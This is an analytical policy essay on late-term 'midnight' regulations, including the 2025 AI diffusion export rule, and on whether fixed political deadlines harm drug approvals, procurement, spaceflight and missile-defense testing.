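Some rules may be late because officials held them back until voters could no longer react. The White House Transition Project's *Midnight Rulemaking* (2016) gives examples of controversial late rules, such as the Clinton administration's ergonomics standards for workplaces and a George W. Bush administration rule that let states decide whether people could carry concealed guns in national parks. The timing does not prove that anyone delayed these rules on purpose. A president who expects to stay in office can also gain by delaying rules, as press reports claimed the Obama White House did with some of the rules for HealthCare.gov.

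### More rules, and perhaps worse ones

The size of the surge depends on what one counts. A 2008 study found that the number of pages in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, rises by an average of 17% in the three months after a presidential election. The study is cited in *Midnight Rules* (2012), from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a small federal agency that studies how other agencies work.

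Counts of rules show a much bigger rise. After the 2020 election, the Trump administration issued three to four times as many new rules as in other periods, NBC Bay Area reported. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Biden's Midnight Unified Agenda* reports that the Biden administration's final agenda listed 126 rulemaking actions of the most expensive kind, and that agencies planned to take 53 of them in December 2024 and January 2025. In two ordinary months, they would have taken fewer than ten. But the 53 were only plans, and 18 of them were for proposed rules, not final ones.

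Late rules can also be costly. They accounted for 93% of the net cost of all rules from Trump's first term, according to American Action Forum's *An Update on Trump Midnight Regulations as the Biden "Day" Breaks* (2021). The share is probably so high because money-saving rules had offset most of the costs of the earlier ones.

The main argument that quality suffers is that reviewers have less time for each rule. If they receive four times as many rules as usual and nobody hires more reviewers, they have a quarter of the time for each. A study quoted by the Congressional Research Service warned that a surge "could overwhelm the institutional review process". Susan Dudley, who led the White House office that reviews major rules at the end of Bush's presidency, has written that the quality of economic analysis falls in these months. Her staff carried out several steps of the review at the same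 time, according to The Regulatory Review. This does harm if one step needs the result of another, for example if officials settle the terms of a rule before economists have estimated its cost. Otherwise it can be harmless, as when Operation Warp Speed made vaccine doses during the trials without weakening the trials.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) took a milder view. It studied past administrations of both parties and concluded that the practice looks worse than it is. Most midnight rules had been under active consideration long before the election, and many were routine. The study found only isolated cases in which an administration might have timed a rule to avoid accountability.

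Both views can be right. Most rules are routine at any time, so a study that counts rules will find mostly routine ones, while critics worry about the few that cost the most. The ACUS finding is also mainly about motives. An agency can work on a rule for years and still rush the end, just as the builders of HealthCare.gov rushed to finish the site after three and a half years.

### What a successor can undo

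A new president has several ways to deal with a predecessor's late rules:

- Freeze unfinished rules. All recent administrations have told agencies to do this immediately after the inauguration.
- Delay published rules that have not yet taken effect. ACUS suggests a delay of up to 60 days, though it took no position on whether agencies may do this without first asking for public comment.
- Rewrite or repeal a rule through the ordinary process, which is slow.
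- Ask Congress to cancel it under the Congressional Review Act.

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress before the rule takes effect. If both houses vote against the rule by simple majorities and the president signs the resolution, the rule is void. A minority of senators cannot block the vote as they can with most bills. The agency may not reissue the rule in "substantially the same form" unless a later law allows it. Presidents rarely want to cancel their own rules, so the act is most useful just after the White House changes party. By mid-2024 Congress had used it to overturn 20 rules, 18 of them from outgoing administrations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* (2024).

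Under a provision known as the look-back, if an agency submits a rule in roughly the last 60 working days of a session, the next Congress gets a new period in which to review it. A rule submitted earlier is normally safe from the next Congress, so in an election year agencies face a deadline months before January 20. Nobody knows the exact date in advance, because it depends on how many days each house meets before the session ends.

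Under the Congressional Review Act, rules finalized late in a presidency are easier for the next Congress to overturn. Estimates of the 2024 cutoff ranged from May 22 to the beginning of August, and agencies prepared for the earliest date. *A Regulatory Surge in April 2024* (Xie, 2024) counted 66 significant final rules that April, nearly five times the monthly average since early 2021. The total number of final rules was 300, not far above the usual 262, so agencies had apparently put their most important and controversial rules first. No earlier election year since 1996 had such an early spike. Agencies had probably learned from 2017, when a Republican Congress and President Trump began overturning rules, 16 in all. Before then, Congress had overturned only one.

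The Congressional Review Act's look-back window turned out to begin on August 16, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, so a rule published at the end of April was three and a half months early. Agencies still rushed rules, but the act had moved much of the rush to before the election, when voters could still judge the results.

In 2025 Trump signed 22 more cancellations, bringing his total to 38 of the 42 ever enacted, according to Ballotpedia (2025). Finishing early did not protect every decision. Jones and Revesz (2026), in *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025*, include among the cancelled rules a plan for an Alaskan oil reserve that dated from April 2022. GAO had determined that the plan was a rule under the act. When an agency has not submitted such a rule to Congress, the review period starts only after Congress publishes GAO's opinion, which can be years after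 the decision. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) argues that Congress has stretched the act beyond the limits in its text.

### The AI diffusion rule

On January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office, the government published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The bureau, known as BIS, is the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of sensitive technology. Its framework, usually called the AI diffusion rule, covered advanced AI chips and divided the world into three tiers, which Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes:

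- 18 allies could buy the chips with almost no restriction.
- Most other countries faced caps, which could rise if a company met strict security standards or a government reached an agreement with the United States.
- Countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could not buy them.

The rule also set the first export controls on model weights, the numbers that encode what an AI model has learned. The controls covered models trained with more than a set amount of computing, except those whose weights were already public. Nobody could send the covered weights to embargoed countries. Elsewhere, only companies based in allied countries could store them, and only in highly secure data centers.

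BIS issued the AI diffusion framework as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency takes comments. It was in force from January 13, but companies did not have to comply until May 15, or until January 2026 for some parts. BIS said the delay would give them time to study the rule and comment on it. ACUS had advised outgoing administrations to consider setting effective dates at least 90 days into the next presidency, so that the successor could review rules before they took effect. The AI diffusion rule's main compliance date had much the same effect, because it fell 115 days into the new presidency.

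Many in the US technology industry warned against the rule before it came out, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. In April, seven Republican senators urged the commerce secretary to withdraw it, arguing that it would burden American companies and push other countries toward cheap Chinese substitutes. Supporters replied that strict controls were necessary to preserve America's lead in computing power and keep advanced AI from its adversaries. On May 13, two days before the compliance date, the new administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it.

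Formal repeal took another 18 months. In June 2025 a trade adviser said she would still advise companies to follow the published rule (Export Compliance Daily, *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say*, 2025). Companies were also unsure whether an older license requirement still applied, because the AI diffusion rule had moved it to another part of the regulations. Since November 2023, BIS had required licenses for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China and other embargoed countries, even if those companies operated elsewhere. BIS issued guidance in 2026 confirming that the requirement still applied (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

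BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, GAO decided in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress before it took effect. GAO rejected Commerce's argument that it had only begun a process.

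BIS finally repealed most of the AI diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, including the controls on model weights. Under the replacement, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. They also need a license if they know a data center will provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. In 2025, National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* warned that repeal without a replacement would leave such remote access uncontrolled.

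### Haste or disagreement?

Some evidence suggests that haste hurt the rule. BIS issued a complex worldwide licensing system in its last week under Biden and asked for comments only afterwards. But Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) described the system as the product of "a broad interagency process". In November 2026, more than two years before the end of Trump's term, BIS again issued a rule before asking for comments, so the procedure is not unique to midnight rules.

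The critics mostly objected to the policy itself, including its caps on friendly countries and burdens on American companies. A longer comment period would not have changed the new administration's mind about these unless it had also led to changes in the rule. Commerce called the approach "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

In the same week of January 2025, BIS issued a second rule that tightened the checks chip factories must make on their customers, to keep advanced chips from reaching China. Companies had only two weeks to comply with parts of it, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). Although this rule was at least as rushed as the first, the Trump administration kept it and made it stricter in November 2026, which shows that a rushed rule can survive a change of administration.

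Disagreement therefore explains the withdrawal of the AI diffusion rule better than haste does, though the late date made withdrawal easier. If BIS had issued the same rule a year earlier, companies would have built compliance systems and foreign governments might have negotiated agreements under it, so the new administration would have had more to dismantle. The rule on chip factories already applied when Trump's officials began their review, which may also have helped it survive.

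### Reversing a rule and reversing a launch

The caps in the AI diffusion rule never took effect because Commerce withdrew the rule before companies had to comply. The delayed compliance date worked like schedule slack after the decision, giving people who saw a fault or disagreed with the rule four months to act before the main requirements applied. NASA had no such period after it launched Challenger, and the 1976 suspension of the swine flu program came too late for people who had already developed Guillain-Barré syndrome.

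The contrast has exceptions. Engineers repaired HealthCare.gov within two months, and an agency whose rule Congress has canceled may not issue a similar one without a new law. A rule that allows something can also have effects that outlast it. Commerce could drop its controls on model weights with a press release and later restore them, but it could not retrieve weights copied abroad in the meantime. Similarly, an agency that rushed to permit the release of a powerful AI model could withdraw its permission within weeks, but the model might already be beyond its control.

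## Whether fixed dates help or harm

Disagreement over policy explained the fate of the AI diffusion rule better than haste did, and poor management explained most of HealthCare.gov's defects. The effect of a deadline is hard to separate from other causes in a single case. Researchers have been better able to isolate it in drug reviews and government purchases, where similar deadlines recur and affect hundreds or thousands of decisions.

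### Why a hard date might help

Without a firm date, officials can keep putting off a hard choice. The University of Toronto's *Megaprojects and the ‘need for speed’* describes a study that linked the timelines of large projects in Toronto and London to political indecision. A date also gives managers a reason to refuse additions. NASA gave up a more powerful version of its Artemis rocket as part of its plan to land in 2028, and CMS cut about half the features on its list before HealthCare.gov's second enrollment period. Leaders can also use a date to keep funding and allies, as James Webb did when he defended Apollo's budget.

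A hard date can also expose failures while they are cheap to fix. Breakthrough Journal argues that for some reactor developers, July 4, 2026 was a "forcing function" that moved them away from development timelines of about a decade. If that is right, the date led them to find faults in a prototype instead of a commercial plant. Companies could have built prototypes without the deadline, but few had.

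In the two decades before 1992, the FDA faced no time limits on reviewing new drugs. Congress then passed a law that required drug companies to pay fees and the agency to work to deadlines. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008). But the fees also paid for more staff, so the deadlines alone don't explain the drop.

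Bent Flyvbjerg, who has studied the cost and timing of large projects at the University of Oxford, is usually cited as a critic of political haste, but he also criticizes slowness. His 2021 paper *Four Ways to Scale Up* argues that people can forecast fairly well about a year ahead but hardly at all beyond three to five years. Longer projects are therefore exposed to more surprises. The paper's worst example is Monju, a Japanese prototype reactor that took 34 years and $12 billion and reportedly generated electricity for about an hour.

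Flyvbjerg recommends gaining speed by building many copies of a small unit, each of which works as soon as it is finished. Tesla planned its battery factory in Nevada as 21 blocks and started production in the first part within about a year of breaking ground. Flyvbjerg calls it a mistake to rely on fast-tracking, which usually means overlapping stages of work that would normally follow one another. By this standard, an early date suits a program that can deliver in pieces. HealthCare.gov might have opened in a few states at a time, but a Moon landing is useful only when complete.

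### Why it might harm

Flyvbjerg and Gardner (2021), in *Infrastructure*, blame rushed planning for most of the trouble with large projects, and say politics is a major cause of the rush. Leaders who want to lock in a project will start construction before anyone has done the basic planning. California's voters approved a high-speed railway in 2008 at an expected cost of $40 billion. The estimate later reached $100 billion, and in 2019 the governor cut the plan back to a line between two small inland cities.

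Flyvbjerg and Gardner add that only 0.5% of major projects worldwide deliver what their backers promised. That figure covers projects with and without political deadlines, so it shows that backers' promises are unreliable but not that fixed dates make them less reliable. The two also advise people to "think slow, act fast", which means spending longer on the plan and then building quickly. The first half of this advice is difficult to follow when a president announces a date before planning starts.

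Deadlines may also encourage people to hide bad news. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), an overview of research on why forecasts go wrong, predicts that deliberate misstatement of costs and benefits, more than honest optimism, is the main bias in the largest projects, because those projects attract the most political pressure and attention from the top. If that is right, progress reports are least trustworthy for the programs that presidents care about most.

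Even an honest agency has reason to put meeting a deadline ahead of the quality of its work. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that everyone can see a missed deadline at once, and that Congress can punish it by cutting the agency's budget. The damage from a poor decision is uncertain and hard to measure, and it may take years to appear.

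### When only money can give way

The Olympic Games have about the firmest date of any large project. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) reports that they had a schedule overrun of 0%, compared with 23% for bridges and tunnels and 45% for railways. Organizers really do meet a hard date, and they pay heavily for it. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) compares cost overruns after inflation:

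| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Share on or under budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 238% | 9% |
| Olympic Games | 159% | 0% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 3% |
| Information technology | 73% | 59% |
| Aerospace | 60% | 9% |
| Rail | 34% | 29% |
| Solar power | 1% | 61% |

*Regression to the Tail* (2020) suggests that the Olympic Games cost so much because neither the date nor the scope can change. International sports bodies decide what an Olympic event requires, so when something goes wrong, the organizers can only spend more. On other large projects, according to the paper, managers often contain costs by letting the schedule slip.

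But *Regression to the Tail* lists five causes besides the date, including the host's legal promise to cover any overrun and the need for each new host to learn the job from the beginning. Nobody has held an Olympics with a flexible date for comparison. The closest case is Tokyo's, which the pandemic delayed from 2020 to 2021, adding billions of dollars to the cost.

Most programs with political deadlines have no such promise of unlimited money. Apollo came closest for a few years, and Artemis is trying to meet its date with a smaller staff. When the budget can't grow, programs face pressure to cut scope and testing instead.

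### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In 2008 the FDA aimed to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs. That March, Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his co-authors Zucker and Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs the agency had approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs it had approved at other times.

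The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers and prepared a detailed letter to the journal. One of its officials, Douglas Throckmorton, said that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, the paper had compared typical drugs with an unusual minority.

Carpenter later admitted the mistakes the FDA had found, but said that the agency's records had errors too and that his conclusion still held. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after corrections, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 (about 13 drugs) later had a severe safety problem. If four of those 13 were in the wrong category, the rate would drop to about 10%, so errors in the records mattered a lot.

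In their 2012 paper, Carpenter and colleagues studied a longer period and used more measures of harm, including withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that those drugs had more problems. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the problems arose because staff ran short of time for the last stage of a review, when they settle the label and the plan for managing risks. Carpenter and colleagues also concede that deadlines could do more good than harm if they bring useful drugs to patients soon enough.

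Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, disputed this result as well. They wrote that the data contained several clear errors and the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting both, they found no statistically significant link between time limits and later safety problems. Nardinelli and Lanthier had also challenged the 2008 paper, in a dispute that involved FDA officials, so neither side was neutral.

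A separate analysis, which HealthDay summarizes, found 1.9 times as many later safety events among drugs approved near the deadline. It also found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half as many events as the others. If speed itself were dangerous, the fastest reviews should have had the worst results. Reviewers probably finish quickly when the evidence is clear and are still reviewing the difficult drugs when the deadline arrives. These drugs might have had more problems even if nobody had hurried. This is the strongest objection to every comparison of this kind, and the available corrections only partly account for it.

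*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) avoids some of the difficulty by studying dates that have no official force. In data from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6% of drug approvals came in December, compared with the 8.3% expected if approvals were spread evenly across months. Approvals also rose just before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before the Lunar New Year in the Asian countries but not in the West. Regulators apparently like to finish pending work before a break.

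Drugs approved in these surges had more reported side effects, including hospitalizations and deaths. The December drugs were no more novel than others, and companies had not timed their applications to reach reviewers at the end of the year. Both findings make it less likely that regulators were just leaving the hardest cases until last. Side effect reports are an imperfect measure because widely used drugs get more of them, but the paper also checked its US results against data on how many people used each drug.

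Cohen and colleagues estimate very roughly that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They say the overall effect on welfare is unclear, because if regulators are normally too cautious, a hasty approval in December may help more patients than it hurts. Hurried regulators could finish reviews just as fast by rejecting drugs, but Cohen and colleagues argue that they approve more because people judge agencies by the number of approvals, which is visible immediately.

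The drug studies show convincingly that deadlines bunch decisions together. They also make it plausible that the bunching lowers the quality of those decisions, but researchers still disagree about how large the effect is and, for the official FDA deadlines, whether it exists.

### The last week of the budget year

NBER's *Use-It-or-Lose-It Budget Rules* (2014) describes Liebman and Mahoney's study of year-end spending, which has a much larger sample of 14.6 million federal contracts from 2004 to 2009. Agencies spent 8.7% of the year's contract money in the last week, compared with 1.9% if spending were spread evenly. An agency that doesn't spend its full budget loses the leftover money and risks a smaller budget next year, because Congress may conclude that it needs less.

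Liebman and Mahoney measured quality using ratings that agencies' chief information officers had given to 686 large technology projects, together worth $130 billion. These officials were rating their own agencies' projects and probably had some reason to be generous. But generosity toward every project would not explain why projects from the last week of the year scored lower than those from the rest of the year.

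The Justice Department was the only agency that could keep unspent technology money. Since 1992 it has been allowed to carry over up to 4% of its annual budget for such projects. In the last week of the year it spent 9.3% of its other contract money, much like other agencies, but only 3.4% of its technology money. Because the same department and managers handled both, the difference is good evidence that the expiry date causes the rush.

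The evidence that it causes the poor quality is weaker. Only one of the department's 15 technology projects was a last-week project. It received the highest rating of the 15, but one project can't establish that carrying money over improves results.

Liebman and Mahoney used a model of agencies' choices to calculate that Congress could get the same value as it does now by giving an agency 87 cents on the dollar and letting it carry unspent money over. A three-month extension of the spending deadline would bring 90% of the benefit. According to Chicago Booth Review (2013), they accept that staff may procrastinate if the money doesn't expire, but they think the risk is worth taking.

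The September date is a deadline for an agency to commit money, not for anyone to finish the work. So the study is evidence about choosing projects in a hurry, which is closer to what Flyvbjerg criticizes than to a hurried launch. The situation in the drug studies is closer to a go/no-go decision, because a regulator has to decide by a certain day whether the evidence is good enough.

### Comparing the programs on five points

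The large programs still matter as evidence because drug reviewers and contract officers were not building anything. The table compares these programs on the conditions that seem most likely to determine whether a fixed date does harm.

| Program | Slack when the date was set | Freedom to cut scope | Who could stop the launch | Would failure show before it did harm? | Could anyone undo the harm? |
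|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | About two years | Little | NASA's leaders | Partly, in flights without a crew | No |
| Space shuttle | Little or none | Some, by flying less often | NASA managers, some of whom never heard the warnings | Yes, earlier flights came back damaged | No |
| HealthCare.gov | Unknown, since leaders had not asked key technical staff | Yes, but CMS used it late | Leaders of CMS and HHS | Yes, in full tests that CMS never completed | Mostly, within two months |
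| Swine flu vaccine, 1976 | None | Yes, by storing the vaccine | Health officials and the president | No, the side effect was too rare for trials | No |
| Covid-19 vaccines, 2020 | None before the election | In the number of doses, not in the trials | FDA and the companies | Mostly, in large trials | No |
| Test reactors, 2026 | Little or none | Yes, the order set no power level | The Energy Department | Mostly, at very low power | Mostly, since the cores held little waste |
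| Artemis, 2028 landing | Little | Yes, except for the landing | NASA's leaders | Partly, if the planned tests go ahead | No |

Apollo, the Covid-19 vaccines and the test reactors went well, although Apollo lost three astronauts on the ground and the reactors have passed only an early milestone. The shuttle, HealthCare.gov and the swine flu program went badly. Artemis has not yet attempted its landing.

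In each success, managers could give up something other than safety evidence. Apollo's managers used their two spare years, the reactor companies built simplified cores, and the FDA let the election pass. Only Apollo clearly had slack, so slack alone does not separate the successes from the failures. HealthCare.gov's managers could have cut features in the spring, but they waited until August and ended up sacrificing tests. The shuttle's managers kept to a crowded schedule by accepting damage that the design did not allow.

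The 1976 swine flu program doesn't fit this pattern well. Its managers let the start slip by three months and kept their trials, but the program still failed because the pandemic never came. If it had, people would probably remember the program as a great success in preparation.

Someone had the formal power to stop each of these launches, so that power explains little about why the outcomes differed. The cases differed in whether those people knew the evidence and were in a position to say no. The FDA's scientists had a published rule to rely on, and the vaccine companies had their own reputations to protect. The senior officials who could have stopped Challenger did not know that engineers had objected. The reactors are a weak test of this, because the Energy Department both approved them and wanted them running by July 4. If the reactors were in fact safe, a careless review would have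 produced the same result as a careful one.

Both shuttle accidents followed years of visible damage to the part that eventually failed. Early warnings like these are more useful if managers have agreed beforehand how they will respond, which nobody had done for the shuttle's foam strikes or for the rare side effects of the swine flu vaccine.

Whether the harm from a failure can be undone doesn't seem to affect a program's chance of success, but it largely determines how serious the failure is. HealthCare.gov opened in worse condition than any of the spacecraft but still met its main enrollment goals. This is a good reason to tolerate an aggressive date for a website and to be wary of one for a crewed landing.

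These comparisons have serious limits. The table has only seven programs, but its five yes-or-no points can combine in 32 ways, so almost any theory could fit it. The entries are also judgments by people who know how the programs turned out, and a warning can easily seem obvious after an accident.

The programs are also famous, usually because they ended in triumph or disaster. Few inquiries or books cover a government office that met an arbitrary date with adequate work, or missed one by a few months without consequences. If most political deadlines end that way, these cases exaggerate both the benefits and the dangers of fixed dates.

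Above all, nobody knows what a later date would have changed, because each program happened only once. Without a deadline, Apollo might have landed in 1971 after more testing, or Congress might have cancelled it in 1967. The drug and contract studies do have comparison groups, but they cover routine decisions by experienced staff, while a first launch is new to the people running it.

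## Ways to keep launch decisions out of the political calendar

Governments have tried several ways of giving the go/no-go decision, or at least a say in it, to people who know the evidence and have no stake in the launch date.

### Regulators, safety panels and separate engineers

An independent regulator has the most direct power, because a company cannot go ahead without its consent. The FDA has this power over vaccines and the NRC over commercial reactors. But a president who wants a faster answer can replace the regulator's leaders or send applicants to another authority, as Trump did when he let the Energy Department approve test reactors.

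NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel can only advise and cannot stop a launch, but it reports to both Congress and the agency's administrator. An administrator who ignores a warning knows that Congress has read it too and will ask about it after an accident. The panel is also more credible because it does not object to everything. In the same report that called the planned Artemis III landing high risk, the panel expressed confidence in NASA's handling of the known risks of Artemis II, according to *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III*. For Artemis II, the panel asked only that NASA's readiness review look closely at the team managing the mission.

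The easiest way for an agency to evade a review panel is to acknowledge its advice and continue as planned. The panel that reviewed Artemis III had raised many of its concerns in earlier reports, but NASA did not change the mission until 2026.

Technical authority is stronger, because its holder can refuse permission. A program manager is normally responsible for cost, schedule and safety together, and can trade one for another without anyone else noticing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted a separate group of engineers to control the shuttle's technical requirements, grant any waivers and decide what counted as an anomaly. NASA headquarters would pay for the group, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Lawrence Mulloy could not then have waived the O-ring restriction six times, and the shuttle's managers could not have refused to classify the October 2002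 foam loss as an anomaly.

The head of the agency can still overrule such engineers. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against the next shuttle launch because foam might come off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to fly anyway and publicly explained why. The two men did not take their objection further, since the crew could wait on the space station for rescue if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery took off on July 4 and returned safely. Everyone knew what the two men had advised and who had accepted the risk, though the safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right.

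### Thresholds, dissent and readiness

Before anyone has seen the results, officials can publish a threshold for the evidence needed to justify a launch. The FDA's requirement of two months of follow-up and the shuttle's crosswind limit were both thresholds of this kind. Officials can still change a threshold after publishing it, but other people will notice.

Agencies can avoid the embarrassment of missing their goals by keeping the goals vague or revising them every year. In April 2004, GAO found both practices at the Missile Defense Agency, the part of the Pentagon that develops defenses against ballistic missiles. The agency had set goals for how often its weapons would succeed without stating its assumptions, such as how many decoys an enemy would use. Within a year, it had also raised the expected cost of its first set of defenses from $6.24 billion to $7.36 billion and cut the planned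 number of ship-based interceptors from 20 to 9.

A protected channel for dissent lets engineers take an objection past their own managers without risking their jobs. The channel works only if the objection reaches someone with the power to act. Thiokol's engineers could speak freely to Marshall's managers the night before the Challenger launch, but those managers did not tell the officials above them about the engineers' objections.

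Managers can also replace the date with a launch window that opens when the work meets certain conditions. James Webb did something like this when he made Apollo 8's trip to the Moon depend on the success of Apollo 7.

According to the Arms Control Association, the US Space Force is buying interceptors for Golden Dome in a similar way, through a prize competition with four milestones. Twelve contractors had passed the first milestone, a set of ground tests, by August 2026. Flight tests begin in 2027, and each team that passes them will receive $126 million. The first team to pass gets another $40 million, so the competition still rewards speed, but a team whose interceptor doesn't work earns nothing for that milestone, even if it is ready early.

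Readiness conditions have two weaknesses. Work without a date can drag on for decades, as it did at Japan's Monju reactor. A leader who is tired of waiting can also announce a date anyway, or lower the standard for "ready".

### A test that Congress requires

For major weapons, Congress combined several of these methods in one law. In 1983 it created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, failed its tests. The Senate vote was 91 to 5, according to a letter from Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). Operational tests check whether a weapon works when ordinary troops use it under realistic conditions, whereas engineers' own tests often follow a script and check whether the parts work as designed.

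The main rules are now in the U.S. Code's *Title 10*:

- The Pentagon may not go beyond low-rate initial production, a small first batch, until someone has completed the operational tests.
- The director must approve the test plan in writing.
- The manufacturer's employees may not take part in the tests, except in jobs they would also do in combat.
- Computer models and simulations do not count as operational tests on their own.
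- The director must report whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

By law, Congress must receive the report before the Pentagon makes its final decision on full production. The report must reach Congress in "precisely the same form" in which it went to the secretary of defense. The secretary may attach comments but cannot edit the report, so any dissent in it reaches Congress unchanged.

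The director has no veto, so once Congress has the report, the secretary can order full production of a weapon the director considers ineffective. The law also restricts how many weapons the Pentagon makes but not when it starts using them, which allowed what happened in 2004.

### The interceptors of 2004

George W. Bush made a defense against long-range missiles a signature promise of his 2000 campaign (CNN, 2002). The technology is difficult because an interceptor rocket has to release a small vehicle that collides with a warhead in space. In August 2000, the Pentagon's test director made 50 recommendations for improving the system's test program, according to GAO.

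In January 2002 the secretary of defense put the military's missile defense programs under the new Missile Defense Agency. The agency would develop defenses in two-year blocks, with no fixed final design. Programs that the Pentagon had treated as major weapons purchases became "elements" of a single research effort. The Pentagon planned to spend $53 billion on it between 2004 and 2009. POGO's *Lack of Oversight in Missile Defense Acquisition Leads to Waste* notes that the agency was exempt from the Pentagon's standard purchasing rule and from some reports that other large programs had to submit.

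On December 17, 2002, President Bush announced that the United States would begin to field missile defenses (White House, *President Announces Progress in Missile Defense Capabilities*, 2002). The Arms Control Association pointed out that an interceptor had failed a test less than a week earlier. Bush called the first deployment "modest" and a starting point for better defenses. A presidential directive set 2004 as the year for the first deployment, and the Missile Defense Agency aimed for September 30, 33 days before the presidential election.

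GAO published two warnings in the months before that date. In February 2004, GAO reported that the agency was acting on most of the test director's recommendations but would not finish many of them by September. For example, the director had wanted more launch sites and more places to attempt an interception, because tests that all follow similar paths reveal less. In its April report, GAO found that:

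- late deliveries of interceptors had delayed the flight tests by 10 months or more
- no component had flown in the form that the agency was going to field
- nobody had tested the system in unscripted, realistic conditions
- the agency would have five interceptors in place by September, where it had planned for up to ten.

Construction of the silos and other buildings in Alaska was on or ahead of schedule, but testing had fallen behind, as it does in many late programs where the visible work stays on schedule. GAO concluded that the system's effectiveness would be "largely unproven" when it went on alert.

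GAO recommended independent, realistic tests of each block that the agency fielded. The Pentagon refused, saying that no law required operational tests of items still in development and that it would hold them after an element was transferred to one of the armed services and before full production. This was a fair reading of the law, since the agency was buying small numbers of interceptors with research money. GAO kept its recommendation because the government was already stockpiling the weapons and preparing to rely on them.

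The missing tests mattered because realistic tests are the best way to find a fault common to all the interceptors. In the 2003 budget year the interceptors hit their target in one of two attempts. If each had an even chance of hitting, independently of the others, and the crew fired all five at a single warhead, at least one would hit 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). If the crew had to fire one at each of five warheads, they would stop all five only 3% of the time (0.5⁵). A common fault would make the 97% figure much too high.

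The Missile Defense Agency put its first interceptors into their silos by the end of September, but this did not show that the system worked. In December, The Washington Times (2004) reported that the Pentagon had deployed it without a ribbon-cutting ceremony. The following March, GAO still described the Pentagon as "on the verge of activating" the system. The interceptor failed to launch in the flight tests of December 2004 and February 2005.

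Later tests went better for a while, but after three consecutive failures Congress used the defense bill for 2013 to demand a plan for correcting the system, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By then 30 interceptors were in silos. The Pentagon delivered its plan seven months late, and GAO found that it did not include the expected effect of the corrections.

A wish to keep the 2000 promise within the term explains the September 30 date at least as well as a wish to impress voters in 2004. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Current Status of Missile Defense Program* (2004) drew attention to how close the date was to the election, and some Democrats had questioned the administration's motives from the start. But September 30 was also the end of the budget year, and the administration was worried about North Korea. If the White House had wanted the system mainly for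 the campaign, it would probably have held a ceremony in October.

Congress later narrowed the gap in the law. Since 2006, if the Pentagon decides to use a major weapon before the final decision on full production, the test director must report to Congress as soon as practicable. In 2017 Congress extended the ban on full production without operational tests to elements of the missile defense system. Neither change would clearly have prevented the 2004 deployment, because the report comes after the decision to use the weapon, and the agency needed only a handful of interceptors rather than full production.

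### Golden Dome and the testers

Golden Dome has the same kind of deadline, because Trump promised a working shield before the end of his term. At the end of April 2025, the Pentagon's test office circulated a memo listing Golden Dome among the programs it would oversee. Shortly afterwards, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office, as Bertrand reported in *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing*.

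Hegseth said a review had found redundant work at the office and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Unnamed sources gave another reason in Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025). They said officials had feared the testers would slow Golden Dome and raise its cost, and had told the White House so. One source said the office heard the program "needed to be successful for Mr. Trump". The same sources described long-standing friction between the testers and the armed services, so Golden Dome may have been the last of several provocations. The timing fits their account, but they are anonymous officials with a stake in the matter, since their office is losing its staff.

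GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the size of the cuts:

| | Before the cuts | Just after | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian positions | 89 | 30 | 45 (January 2026) |
| Positions in the space and strategic weapons group | 14 | 3 | 9 (January 2026) |
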